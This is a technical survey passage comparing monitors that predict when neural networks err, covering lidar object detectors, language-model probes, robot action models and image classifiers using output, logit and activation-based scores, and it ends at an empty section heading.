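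TRIM reads activations from up to three places in CenterPoint: an early block of layers with 128 channels, a middle block with 256, and the "neck", a later stage with 256. It reduces each channel, which is a grid of values, to five numbers: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, 5th percentile and 95th percentile. With all three places, a frame becomes 5 × (128 + 256 + 256) = 3,200 numbers. A small convolutional network takes these summaries for the current frame and the three before it, which span 1.5 seconds, and outputs the probability that the detector has missed an object in the current frame. The five statistics capture how strongly each channel responds but not where, so TRIM cannot locate the missed object.

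The researchers used nuScenes, which has 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, labelled twice a second. They trained TRIM on 560 scenes, chose its settings on another 140 and tested it on 150 more. The training scenes had 3,040 error frames out of 22,507, and the test scenes had 918 out of 6,019 (about 15%). The false-alarm rates in the following table are for thresholds that catch 95% of error frames.

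| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score, one frame | 0.436 | 0.957 |
| Highest confidence score, averaged over four frames | 0.423 | 0.959 |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 | 0.874 |
| TRIM, all three places, one frame | 0.679 | 0.826 |
| TRIM, all three places, four frames | 0.692 | 0.827 |
| TRIM, early and middle blocks, one frame | 0.686 | 0.818 |
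| TRIM, early and middle blocks, four frames | 0.704 | 0.759 |

The nearest-neighbour monitor and the single-frame version of TRIM with all three places take the same 3,200 numbers as input. The difference between their AUROCs, 0.617 for nearest-neighbour and 0.679 for TRIM, is therefore a fair measure of what TRIM gained by learning from failures. Extra frames added less, raising the AUROC of this version of TRIM to 0.694 with two frames and 0.697 with eight.

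The two confidence monitors, which treat a frame as suspicious when the detector's highest confidence score is low, did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that error frames tend to contain more objects, so there is more to miss but also a better chance that one object is easy to detect and gets a high score. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.564, so even this crude sign of a busy scene carries some information. The researchers did not test the number of predicted boxes as a monitor, so it is hard to know how much of TRIM's 0.704 comes from recognising crowded roads.

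TRIM worked best with the early and middle blocks combined, which gave an AUROC of 0.704. Adding the neck lowered this to 0.692. Alone, the middle block scored 0.694, the early block 0.661 and the neck 0.637. By contrast, Yatbaz and colleagues' previous monitor for laser scans had worked better with early layers. They attribute this to those layers' finer spatial resolution, which suits sparse point clouds.

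These results are far from usable as an alarm. The next table shows the best version's false-alarm rates as shares of all test frames.

| Errors caught | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.203 | 27% |
| 80% | 0.122 | 0.031 | 0.425 | 22% |
| 95% | 0.145 | 0.008 | 0.643 | 18% |

An alarm that went off at random would be correct 15% of the time. To catch 95% of errors, TRIM has to flag 79% of all frames. At two frames a second, that means more than one false alarm every second, too many for a car to brake for each one. The share of errors caught at a fixed threshold also varies between training runs. With the threshold set at 0.5, the best version caught an average of 66% of errors across three runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

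TRIM predicted errors half a second ahead about as well as current ones, with an AUROC of 0.697 for the version with all three places. This may not be early warning, because the detector may still miss the same object half a second later. Yatbaz and colleagues describe TRIM as a supervisory signal that needs little computation and can be combined with other evidence. The final network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the extraction of the activations.

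### Wrong answers from language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes hidden states layer by layer, then a probability for every possible next token. A simple output monitor can use these probabilities to flag answers that contain an improbable token. The usual internal monitor is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the hidden states whether the answer is right.

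Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest probes. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model answered correctly, μ_true, and for those it got wrong, μ_false. The difference *w* = μ_true − μ_false is a direction in the space of hidden states. With μ as the midpoint between the two averages, the score for a new hidden state *h* is

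score(*h*) = (*h* − μ)ᵀ*w* / ‖*w*‖,

and a low score predicts a wrong answer.

Probes can predict errors much better than token probabilities can when the test questions resemble the training questions. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) compares the two on several datasets. With Mistral-7B-Instruct and trivia questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.85, against 0.75 for the best score based on token probabilities. On a test of whether gender stereotypes mislead the model about who a pronoun refers to, the probe's AUROC was 0.92, against 0.59. With Llama 3 8B and mathematics problems, it was 0.95, against 0.89.

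These figures depend on reading the hidden state at the token that carries the actual answer, such as the name of a city within a longer sentence. The trivia probe with Mistral reached only 0.76 when it read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. *HARISSA* (2026), which describes self-checks for models that run on local devices, likewise reports better predictions from the hidden state after the answer than before it. An alarm before the answer saves the computation needed to write it, but it cannot take into account what the model goes on to write.

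Some of what a probe finds may already be in the logits. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The correct answer was yes for half of them, but the model answered yes every time. A probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training data. The difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.89 without any training. The logit for "yes" was always higher, but by a smaller margin for invalid conclusions, so moving the decision threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the gap between the two methods was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the logit difference.

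When the models wrote their own conclusions, the text alone was enough to predict errors. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe reached 0.82. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise in the text. Villuri and colleagues also found that grading answers by matching keywords made the probes look better than they were, because the grades then depended partly on the same surface features. The same problem could affect the earlier comparison, since *LLMs Know More Than They Show* graded most of its datasets with automatic rules.

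A probe can also succeed by recognising hard questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to predictions across different questions once the comparison included question difficulty. They could still distinguish a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question, so they encoded more than difficulty. Difficulty is a useful signal for a monitor, but a classifier given only the question may provide it with less computation. In *HARISSA*, a question-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.74 on a set of varied reasoning tasks and 0.53 on medical questions, where success depends more on whether the model has learned a particular fact.

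Longer reasoning makes errors harder to predict in advance. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems before it began to write. When they raised its reasoning setting from low to high, its success rate increased from 87% to 92%, but the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe scored 0.79, 0.67 and 0.76 at the low, medium and high settings. The researchers conclude that the information is still present at the high setting but no longer lies along a single direction. The dip at the medium setting suggests that a non-linear probe does not reliably solve the problem.

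### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

A monitor in use will meet kinds of questions that were not in its probe's training data. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* tested this by training probes on each of ten datasets and applying them to the others. Most results were above chance, but a score based on token probabilities, which needs no training, usually did about as well or better. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. The paper also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, because a reversed signal still carries information. In operation nobody would know to reverse it, so these modest results, if anything, overstate how well the probes would perform.

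Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had more success with factual questions. They trained their probe on trivia questions, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on questions about the countries of cities, the birth years of notable people and the winners of Olympic medals. Depending on the model, the probe beat the best alternative by 5 to 18 AUROC points on cities, 10 to 22 on people and 4 to 15 on medals. The alternatives were the model's stated confidence and classifiers that read the question text. The comparison did not include token probabilities, which might have done as well as the probe. The probe also transferred to simple sums, but neither it nor any alternative predicted success well on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. More training data did not help on GSM8K.

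In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found a larger drop. They trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using six kinds of task, including legal questions, school science and finding security flaws in code. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different error-related neurons. The classifiers may instead have overfitted. Training each one meant selecting from more than 300,000 neurons using only 1,000 questions, and repeated runs selected sets of neurons that overlapped by less than half. Either way, an engineer could not train one of these classifiers on trivia and rely on it for legal questions.

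*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third. Neither its new method nor a standard linear probe transferred robustly, which the paper suggests was due to differences in answer format and type of error.

Probes can also transfer poorly between datasets that share a task label. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes on a separate "observer" model that reads other models' text to detect unsupported claims. The researchers trained the probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval. Across four observer models, AUROC on HaluEval was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, which was 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth's summaries.

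### Distance scores for unfamiliar text

The distance methods for images also work on text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied them to a model that summarises BBC news articles. They averaged the final hidden states over the tokens of an article, or of its summary, into one vector. They then calculated the vector's Mahalanobis distance from a Gaussian fitted to the training data and subtracted its distance from a second Gaussian fitted to general web text. This relative distance is high when a text resembles general web text more than BBC news.

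The researchers compared relative distance with perplexity, an output score that rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens it writes. When they gave the model articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42 for telling them from BBC articles, because the model was more confident on the unfamiliar articles. The relative distance of the summaries had an AUROC of 0.96. On chat conversations, which are much less like news, perplexity improved to 0.85 and relative distance to 0.998.

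Recognising unfamiliar text is a different task from recognising a bad summary. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate summaries of articles and conversations from four datasets. They measured how well each score agreed with these ratings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table reverses the signs, so a positive value means that summaries with more suspicious scores tended to be rated worse.

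| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, by adding their ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, the distance was almost useless for predicting summary quality. It helped on the mixed collection, probably because the model wrote worse summaries for the datasets furthest from its training data. Perplexity was weaker on unfamiliar text, and its agreement with human ratings fell to 0.068 on chat conversations. The sum of the two scores' ranks nearly matched perplexity on familiar articles and beat both scores on the mixed collection. These experiments used models with separate parts for reading and writing. Ren and colleagues expected the method to work on single-part models such as GPT-3, but they did not test this.

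### Failing robots

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. One model handles many tasks, and engineers expect it to attempt new ones. *SAFE* (2025) argues that unfamiliarity is therefore a poor warning sign. Failures are also common. The paper cites success rates of 80% to 90% on familiar tasks and 30% to 60% on new ones.

SAFE is an error predictor that reads the model's last hidden layer at each step. In one version, a small network gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total of these values. In the other, a recurrent network (LSTM) processes the steps in order. The training labels mark only whether a whole attempt succeeded, so if a robot drops a pot, the steps before the drop are labeled as failure along with those after it. The tests covered both tasks used in training and unseen tasks,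 in four combinations of model and simulator.

| Monitor | AUROC, seen tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Least probable token (two combinations only) | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, running total | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The distance monitors here use failed attempts as well as successful ones, the same examples SAFE uses. They subtract the distance to failed attempts from the distance to successful ones. On seen tasks, training a network on those examples worked almost no better than measuring distances. On unseen tasks SAFE did better, but most of its advantage came from one simulator, SimplerEnv, where its running-total version scored 0.85 and nearest neighbours scored 0.71. In SimplerEnv, the researchers tested only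 one unseen task at a time for each of two robots. Excluding SimplerEnv reduces SAFE's average advantage from 4 points to about 1 across the remaining three combinations.

Sampling ten actions at each step gave steady results but made one of the models 2.2 times slower, while SAFE added less than a millisecond. The researchers also tested SAFE on a real robot arm, where the running-total version gave the best results. They collected 30 failed and 30 successful attempts at each of 13 tasks, for a total of 390 physical failures. In simulation, they left out the task of picking up a drink can because the model succeeded 98% of the time. This is sensible for an experiment, but it means the method is hardest to train and test on the tasks the robot performs most reliably.

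### When the error predictor meets something new

An error predictor is a trained model, so like the network it monitors, it can be wrong about inputs unlike its own training data. For example, consider a linear probe on the layer with two neurons whose training points lie in a narrow diagonal band. Suppose that correct answers centre on (3, 3) and errors on (1, 1). Then *w* and the midpoint are both (2, 2), and a typical correct answer scores 1.4. A new input at (6, 0) is far from the band, but it also scores 1.4 because the probe responds only to differences along the diagonal. A distance monitor would reject this input, since its squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the band would be about 180.

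Error predictors have a real disadvantage on entirely new inputs, because they may give an unjustified reassuring score where a distance monitor will tend to raise an alarm, perhaps needlessly. But the robot experiments show that a distance monitor is not always the safer choice. In SimplerEnv, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 0.88 on seen tasks to 0.53 on unseen ones, close to chance, while that of SAFE's running total fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. An error predictor can work on new tasks if failures produce similar activations across tasks. The results on language models suggest that they do for different kinds of factual question, but often not for tasks that need different skills.

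More training data cannot teach a monitor to detect every error. Suppose that fog hides a pedestrian so well that a detector's early layers respond exactly as they would to an empty road. The later layers compute their activations from the early ones, so their activations will also be identical, and a monitor that reads only activations cannot distinguish the two scenes. Detecting this kind of error requires other information, such as data from a second sensor or a measurement of visibility.

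Engineers can look for the other blind spots before deployment by leaving a category of failures out of the training data. For a driving system, they could train the predictor without any night scenes and test how many night-time errors it catches. The tests on unseen robot tasks and unseen subjects follow this design, but Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM only on new scenes from the same dataset, with the same detector. Tests that leave out a category can cover only those that engineers have thought of and have recorded failures for.

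## What does reading the inside add to reading the output?

An output monitor needs no record of the training activations and often no access to the hidden layers, so an internal monitor has to perform better to justify the extra work. The confidence scores that Yatbaz and colleagues compared with TRIM did worse than chance at predicting missed objects, but they were very simple scores for an object detector. Researchers have compared the two kinds of monitor much more thoroughly on image classifiers. Most of these comparisons test how well the monitors detect images from another dataset, rather than the classifier's wrong answers.

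### Scores computed from the logits

Suppose that a classifier has *C* classes and gives an image the logits ℓ₁ to ℓ_C. Three common scores use only these numbers:

maximum softmax probability = max_c exp(ℓ_c) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

maximum logit = max_c ℓ_c

energy = log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

With each of these scores, the monitor raises an alarm when the value is too low. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the energy, so a high value triggers the alarm instead.

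The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy, so softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 0.982 | 5 | 5.02 |
| (9, 5) | 0.982 | 9 | 9.02 |
| (5, 5) | 0.500 | 5 | 5.69 |

Softmax measures how clearly one class stands out, while the maximum logit and energy mainly measure how strongly the network responds. Softmax gives the first two images the same score, although the network responded much more strongly to the second. The maximum logit gives the first and third the same score, although no class stood out for the third, and energy rates the third as more normal than the first. Softmax is therefore suited to detecting confusion between known classes, and the other two to detecting images that resemble none of them.

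ODIN, the method in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divides every logit by a temperature *T* before applying softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even and gives the weaker classes more influence on the score. For example, with *T* = 1, the logits (6, 4, 0) give a maximum probability of 0.879 and the logits (6, 3, 3) give 0.909. With *T* = 10, the maximums are 0.422 and 0.403, so the order reverses. ODIN also changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, then runs the network again. This tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. Finding that direction requires computing a gradient through the whole network, so ODIN needs more access and more time than the other output scores.

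Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed LogitGap, a score equal to the average difference between the largest logit and the others. They found that familiar images tend to have a higher largest logit and lower remaining logits than unfamiliar ones. They usually include only the largest few logits, because the smallest ones are similar for both kinds of image and add noise.

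LogitGap is closely related to ODIN's temperature. When *T* is very large, exp(ℓ/*T*) is nearly 1 + ℓ/*T*, and the maximum softmax probability is approximately

1/*C* + (ℓ_max − ℓ_mean) / (*CT*).

This ranks images by the gap between the largest logit and the average, as LogitGap does when it includes every class. Liang and colleagues prove that LogitGap does at least as well as softmax at temperatures above 2(*C* − 1), or 1,998 for 1,000 classes. At such high temperatures, the two scores rank images almost identically, so the proof establishes little advantage for LogitGap.

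GEN, another output score, adds up *p*^γ(1 − *p*)^γ over the most probable classes, where *p* is a class's predicted probability. Each term is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and largest when *p* is 0.5, so a high total means an uncertain answer. A small γ gives the less probable classes more weight.

### Clipping the activations before scoring

ReAct is harder to classify. It replaces every activation in the last hidden layer that exceeds a threshold *c* with *c*, recomputes the logits, and then usually calculates the energy from them. It is meant for unfamiliar images that produce a few very large activations, which in turn produce a large logit.

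For example, suppose a class's logit is the sum of four activations. An ordinary image produces (2, 2, 2, 2) and a logit of 8, while an unfamiliar image produces (9, 0, 0, 0) and a logit of 9. The maximum logit makes the unfamiliar image look more normal. Clipping each activation at 3 leaves the ordinary image's logit at 8 but lowers the unfamiliar image's logit to 3.

Researchers disagree about how to classify ReAct. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) groups it with methods that modify activations or weights and then apply an energy-style score. Zou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GAFD-CC*, count it as a feature-based method. This report counts it as an internal monitor because it reads and changes hidden activations, although it does not compare them with the activations of any class. It can therefore benefit from access to the hidden layer without measuring any distance.

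Zou and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using six datasets of unfamiliar images. One of these, ImageNet-O, contains images chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. The second column below is the average over the other five.

| Score | AUROC, six datasets | AUROC without ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.741 | 0.832 |
| Maximum logit | 0.797 | 0.874 |
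| ODIN | 0.793 | 0.864 |
| Energy | 0.798 | 0.874 |
| ReAct, then energy | 0.860 | 0.928 |
| ViM (residual and logits) | 0.840 | 0.866 |

Clipping raised energy's AUROC by more than 5 points in both columns. ViM, which measures how far the features lie outside their usual directions, beat energy only because of ImageNet-O. On that dataset, softmax had an AUROC of 0.286, so the network was usually more confident about unfamiliar images than ordinary ones. Whether reading the features appears to help can therefore depend on the choice of test datasets.

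### Comparing several answers

An output monitor can also compare several answers instead of scoring one. In an ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same task, run them all on each image and treat disagreement as a warning. This multiplies the computation by the number of networks, and it fails when they all make the same mistake, which is more likely if they learned from the same data.

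Dropout sampling needs only one trained network. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. The monitor keeps dropout on in operation, runs the same image through the network perhaps ten times and measures how much the answers vary. Each repeat requires running the whole network, unless the dropout affects only the last few layers.

Consistency checks compare a network's outputs on successive camera frames. As an aircraft approaches a runway, the bounding box around the runway should grow smoothly in the image. If the box suddenly jumps sideways while the aircraft flies steadily, at least one of the outputs is wrong. Such a check can also reveal a missed object, such as when a detector finds a pedestrian in two frames but not in the frame between them. It cannot catch an error that persists, such as a detector mistaking the same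 road for the runway in every frame.

### What the last layer discards

Most classifiers calculate the logits from the last hidden layer's features *z* as ℓ = *Wz* + *b*, where each row of *W* contains the weights for one class. If two feature vectors differ only in a direction that *W* maps to zero, they produce the same logits.

Suppose there are two classes, with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and *b* is zero. One image has the features (5, 1, 0) and another has (5, 1, 8). Both have the logits (5, 1), so both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.982 and an energy of 5.02. No monitor that reads only the logits can distinguish them. But the feature vectors are 8 apart, and if the third feature is always close to 0 in the training data, an internal monitor can easily recognise the second image as unusual.

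Dropout on these three features would not help, because turning the third feature on or off does not change the logits. An ensemble might help, since another network's last layer would probably discard different directions.

When a network has more features (*D*) than classes (*C*), *W* discards at least *D* − *C* independent directions. The ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its logits omit at least 1,048 directions. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has only 768 features for the same 1,000 classes, so its last layer need not discard any, and it may be possible to reconstruct the features exactly from the full set of logits. A single score such as energy would still lose most of that information.

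Features must contain at least as much information as logits, because the network computes the logits from them. The best possible internal monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible output monitor. But this argument also applies to the raw image, which contains at least as much information as the features. It also covers only the best possible monitors, and a particular distance score may not use the information well.

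A distance score can lose a useful signal among irrelevant features. Suppose that a layer has 1,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1 in ordinary images, and that unfamiliar images differ only by a shift of 3 in one feature. A monitor that checked this feature alone would have an AUROC of about 0.97. A monitor that used the squared Mahalanobis distance over all 1,000 features would have an AUROC of about 0.56, because the shift adds 9 to a total that averages 1,000 and has a standard deviation of 45.

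*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that, in general, only a few feature dimensions help to identify unfamiliar images, and that the useful dimensions depend on what those images are. Engineers who have only ordinary images therefore cannot know in advance which features to check.

### Separating confidence from the residual

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, tried to use the features more selectively. They split each feature vector *z* into a part along the weights of the predicted class, *w*, and a residual at right angles to it:

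*z*_∥ = (*z*ᵀ*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

*z*_⊥ = *z* − *z*_∥

They found that ordinary images of a class tend to have residuals pointing in a similar direction, while unfamiliar images that the network assigns to that class do not. CORE, their monitor, uses this in four steps:

1. For each class, average the residuals of the training images and keep the direction of the average.
2. For a new image, calculate the cosine between its residual and the stored direction for the predicted class.
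3. Calculate the energy of the logits.
4. Put both scores on the same scale, using their means and standard deviations on the training data, and add them.

In the example with three features, the network predicts the first class for both images, so the residuals are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 8). If the training residuals point along (0, 1, 0), their cosines with that direction are 1 and 0.12, and CORE would rate the second image as much more suspicious.

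The residual is at right angles only to the weights of the predicted class, so the other logits can still depend on it. In the example, the middle number in each residual is the logit of the second class. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe the residual as everything the classifier discards and as invisible to methods that use logits.

The researchers compared CORE with 16 existing scores on five combinations of network and training data. Two networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, were trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the other three on ImageNet. Each network was tested on eight datasets of unfamiliar images. The table shows average AUROCs for some of the scores.

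| Score | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
| Maximum logit | 0.802 | 0.772 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.810 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| ReAct | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.818 | 0.867 | 0.822 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 | 0.727 |
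| Mahalanobis distance | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
| ViM | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.896 | 0.816 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.849 |

Two of the internal monitors, nearest neighbours and the plain Mahalanobis distance, did worse on average than the simplest output score. Normalising the feature vectors made the Mahalanobis distance one of the best scores, averaging 2.6 points above the maximum logit. CORE averaged 3.9 points above the maximum logit. These gains are useful, but with thresholds that accept 95% of ordinary images, CORE still accepted most unfamiliar images, 59% on average, compared with 67% for the maximum logit and 71% for softmax.

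The nearest-neighbour AUROC of 0.448 on ViT-B/16 understates how well the method performs with the full training set. For the ImageNet networks, each method that needs training features received only about 1% of the images, or 13 per class. With 10% of the images, the AUROC on ViT-B/16 fell to 0.370, but with all of them it rose to 0.778. Using the full training set for the three ImageNet networks would raise the method's overall average from 0.727 to 0.811, level with the maximum logit.

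Yang and colleagues blame hubness, in which a few stored vectors become the nearest neighbours of many unrelated images. The choice of *k* may also have contributed. Each class has 13 images, so any *k* above 13 must include neighbours from other classes.

The small sample suits CORE, which has to estimate only one direction per class. Using all the training images improved its ImageNet results by less than 1 point. The researchers were testing their own method and chose both the competitors and the conditions. However, CORE still outperformed the normalised Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet by 1.6 points when both used the full sample.

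CORE's advantage comes from combining the two signals. Energy alone averaged 0.806 and the residual alone 0.813, but together they reached 0.849. Replacing energy with the maximum logit gave 0.848, so the choice of output score hardly mattered. The two signals were only weakly correlated in most settings, so they tended to fail on different images.

A very high value of one signal can cancel a low value of the other in the sum, so the sum does not strictly follow the rule the paper describes, which is to raise an alarm if either signal is abnormal. A soft minimum, which is closer to that rule, averaged 0.838.

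The results do not fit well with the idea that these gains come from the directions the last layer discards.

| Network | Directions that the logits must omit | Gain from adding the residual to energy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | at least 412 | 1.8 points |
| WideResNet | at least 540 | 3.6 points |
| ResNet-50 | at least 1,048 | 4.7 points |
| ViT-B/16 | possibly none | 5.0 points |
| Swin-B | at least 24 | 6.7 points |

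The gain was largest for the two transformers, whose logits necessarily lose the least information. The evidence is inconclusive because it covers only five networks, and their training data differ. But much of the benefit seems to come from comparing an image with typical examples of its predicted class, which energy and softmax scores do not do, and less from information missing from the logits. An output monitor could in principle make a similar comparison by storing typical logits for each class.

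### Comparisons without a new score to promote

Papers that introduce a monitor usually report that it is the best one. Pasarkar and Dieng reported that their novelty score performed best, with an average AUROC of 0.885 on ImageNet across a ResNet-50 and two transformers. Among the existing methods, the best internal monitor was the normalised relative Mahalanobis distance at 0.868, only about 1.5 points above GEN (0.854), an output monitor that needs no training data. Softmax reached 0.817 and nearest neighbours 0.791.

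Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 21 methods. They did not propose a new one, but the 21 include one that Krumpl and colleagues had published earlier. They used eight datasets of unfamiliar images and 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Because the networks share an architecture, differences between them come from training.

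The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and monitor accounted for 21%, far more than either one alone. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the best monitor on one network will be the best on another, even if both are ResNet-50s trained on the same images. *SABRE* (2026) also questions whether a monitor's benchmark performance is stable enough to rely on in deployment.

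Krumpl and colleagues also separated two tasks that most benchmarks combine. They tested how well each score distinguished unfamiliar images from ordinary images the network classified correctly, and from ordinary images it misclassified. They then tested whether each score could find the misclassified images among the ordinary ones. The table shows three of the methods. GRAM is an internal monitor that records how strongly pairs of features respond together at several depths of the network.

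| Score | Unfamiliar against correct | Unfamiliar against misclassified | Misclassified against correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Softmax was slightly the best of the three when the network had classified the ordinary images correctly. Its AUROC fell sharply when the ordinary images were misclassified, because it gave them low scores too, as it did unfamiliar images. This is a weakness if the goal is to detect only unfamiliar images, but an advantage if the goal is to reject wrong answers. GRAM's result in the last column is no better than chance.

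*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* supports this with different experiments. It compares 22 scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four collections of small photographs. On both types of network, scores based on predicted probabilities, such as softmax and GEN, were best at finding misclassified images.

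On the convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did best on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. Scores that compare features with class means or decision boundaries became more competitive as the images differed more. On the transformers, the best scores usually measured how much of a feature vector lay outside its usual directions, but no single kind of score was best when the images resembled the training data.

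Yang and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 show a similar pattern. On SSB-Hard, whose images resemble ImageNet's classes, softmax had an AUROC of 0.707, while nearest neighbours scored 0.493, no better than chance. On a dataset of textures, softmax scored 0.789 and nearest neighbours 0.928.

### Why the ranking changes

Different networks produce different patterns of activation. Convolutional networks usually apply ReLU before the last layer, so many features are zero and a few can be very large. Transformers typically end with layer normalisation, which rescales each image's features and leaves both positive and negative values. A rule designed for one pattern can destroy the information in the other.

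ASH, which sets all but the largest activations to zero, can do worse than chance on some networks. In Yang and colleagues' test, its AUROC was 0.837 on ResNet-50 but 0.368 on ViT-B/16. ReAct did not have this problem in that test and beat the energy score on all three ImageNet networks. In Krumpl and colleagues' experiments, however, ReAct's performance depended on how the network was trained, and it worked best, or nearly so, on the network with standard training.

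Modern training methods often blend pairs of images or paste part of one image into another, then adjust the labels to match. This can make a classifier more accurate, but according to Krumpl and colleagues, it also compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Across their networks, monitoring improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50. Above that, monitoring got slightly worse as accuracy rose, though the correlation was very weak.

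*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* relates the ranking to "neural collapse". In a strongly collapsed network, the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean, and that mean points in nearly the same direction as the class's weights. This favours scores that compare features with class means or boundaries. In a weakly collapsed network, the means and weights point in different directions, which favours scores based on residuals. The measured mismatch between means and weights was 0.03 to 0.13 for the convolutional networks and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. But only the transformers had been pretrained on other data, so the difference may not be due to architecture alone.

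The paper also tests whether an engineer could use eight such measurements to choose scores for a new network without any unfamiliar images. After learning from one type of convolutional network, the method shortlisted about 8 of the 22 scores for another. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed score did, reducing the shortfall by 55% to 80%.

That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the engineer still has to choose from the shortlist. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the reduction was about 36% for unfamiliar images that were close or moderately close to the training data, and 65% for the most distant ones. On transformers and larger ImageNet networks, a random shortlist did about as well, so the shape of a network's features is not yet a reliable basis for choosing a monitor.

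Some changes in ranking may also come from software errors. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 monitors on a network that recognises handwritten digits and found that their ranking changed greatly with the type of unusual image. On digits with inverted colours, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.79 and energy only 0.21. The two scores should nearly agree when one logit is much larger than the rest. Instead, their AUROCs add up to 1 for noise, contrast changes, inversion, rotation and Japanese characters, as would happen if the tool reversed the sign of one score.

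Reversed signs don't explain all the changes, though. Energy scored 0.82 on the Japanese characters and 0.21 on the inverted digits, so it would fail on one of the two with either sign.

### When an output monitor is enough

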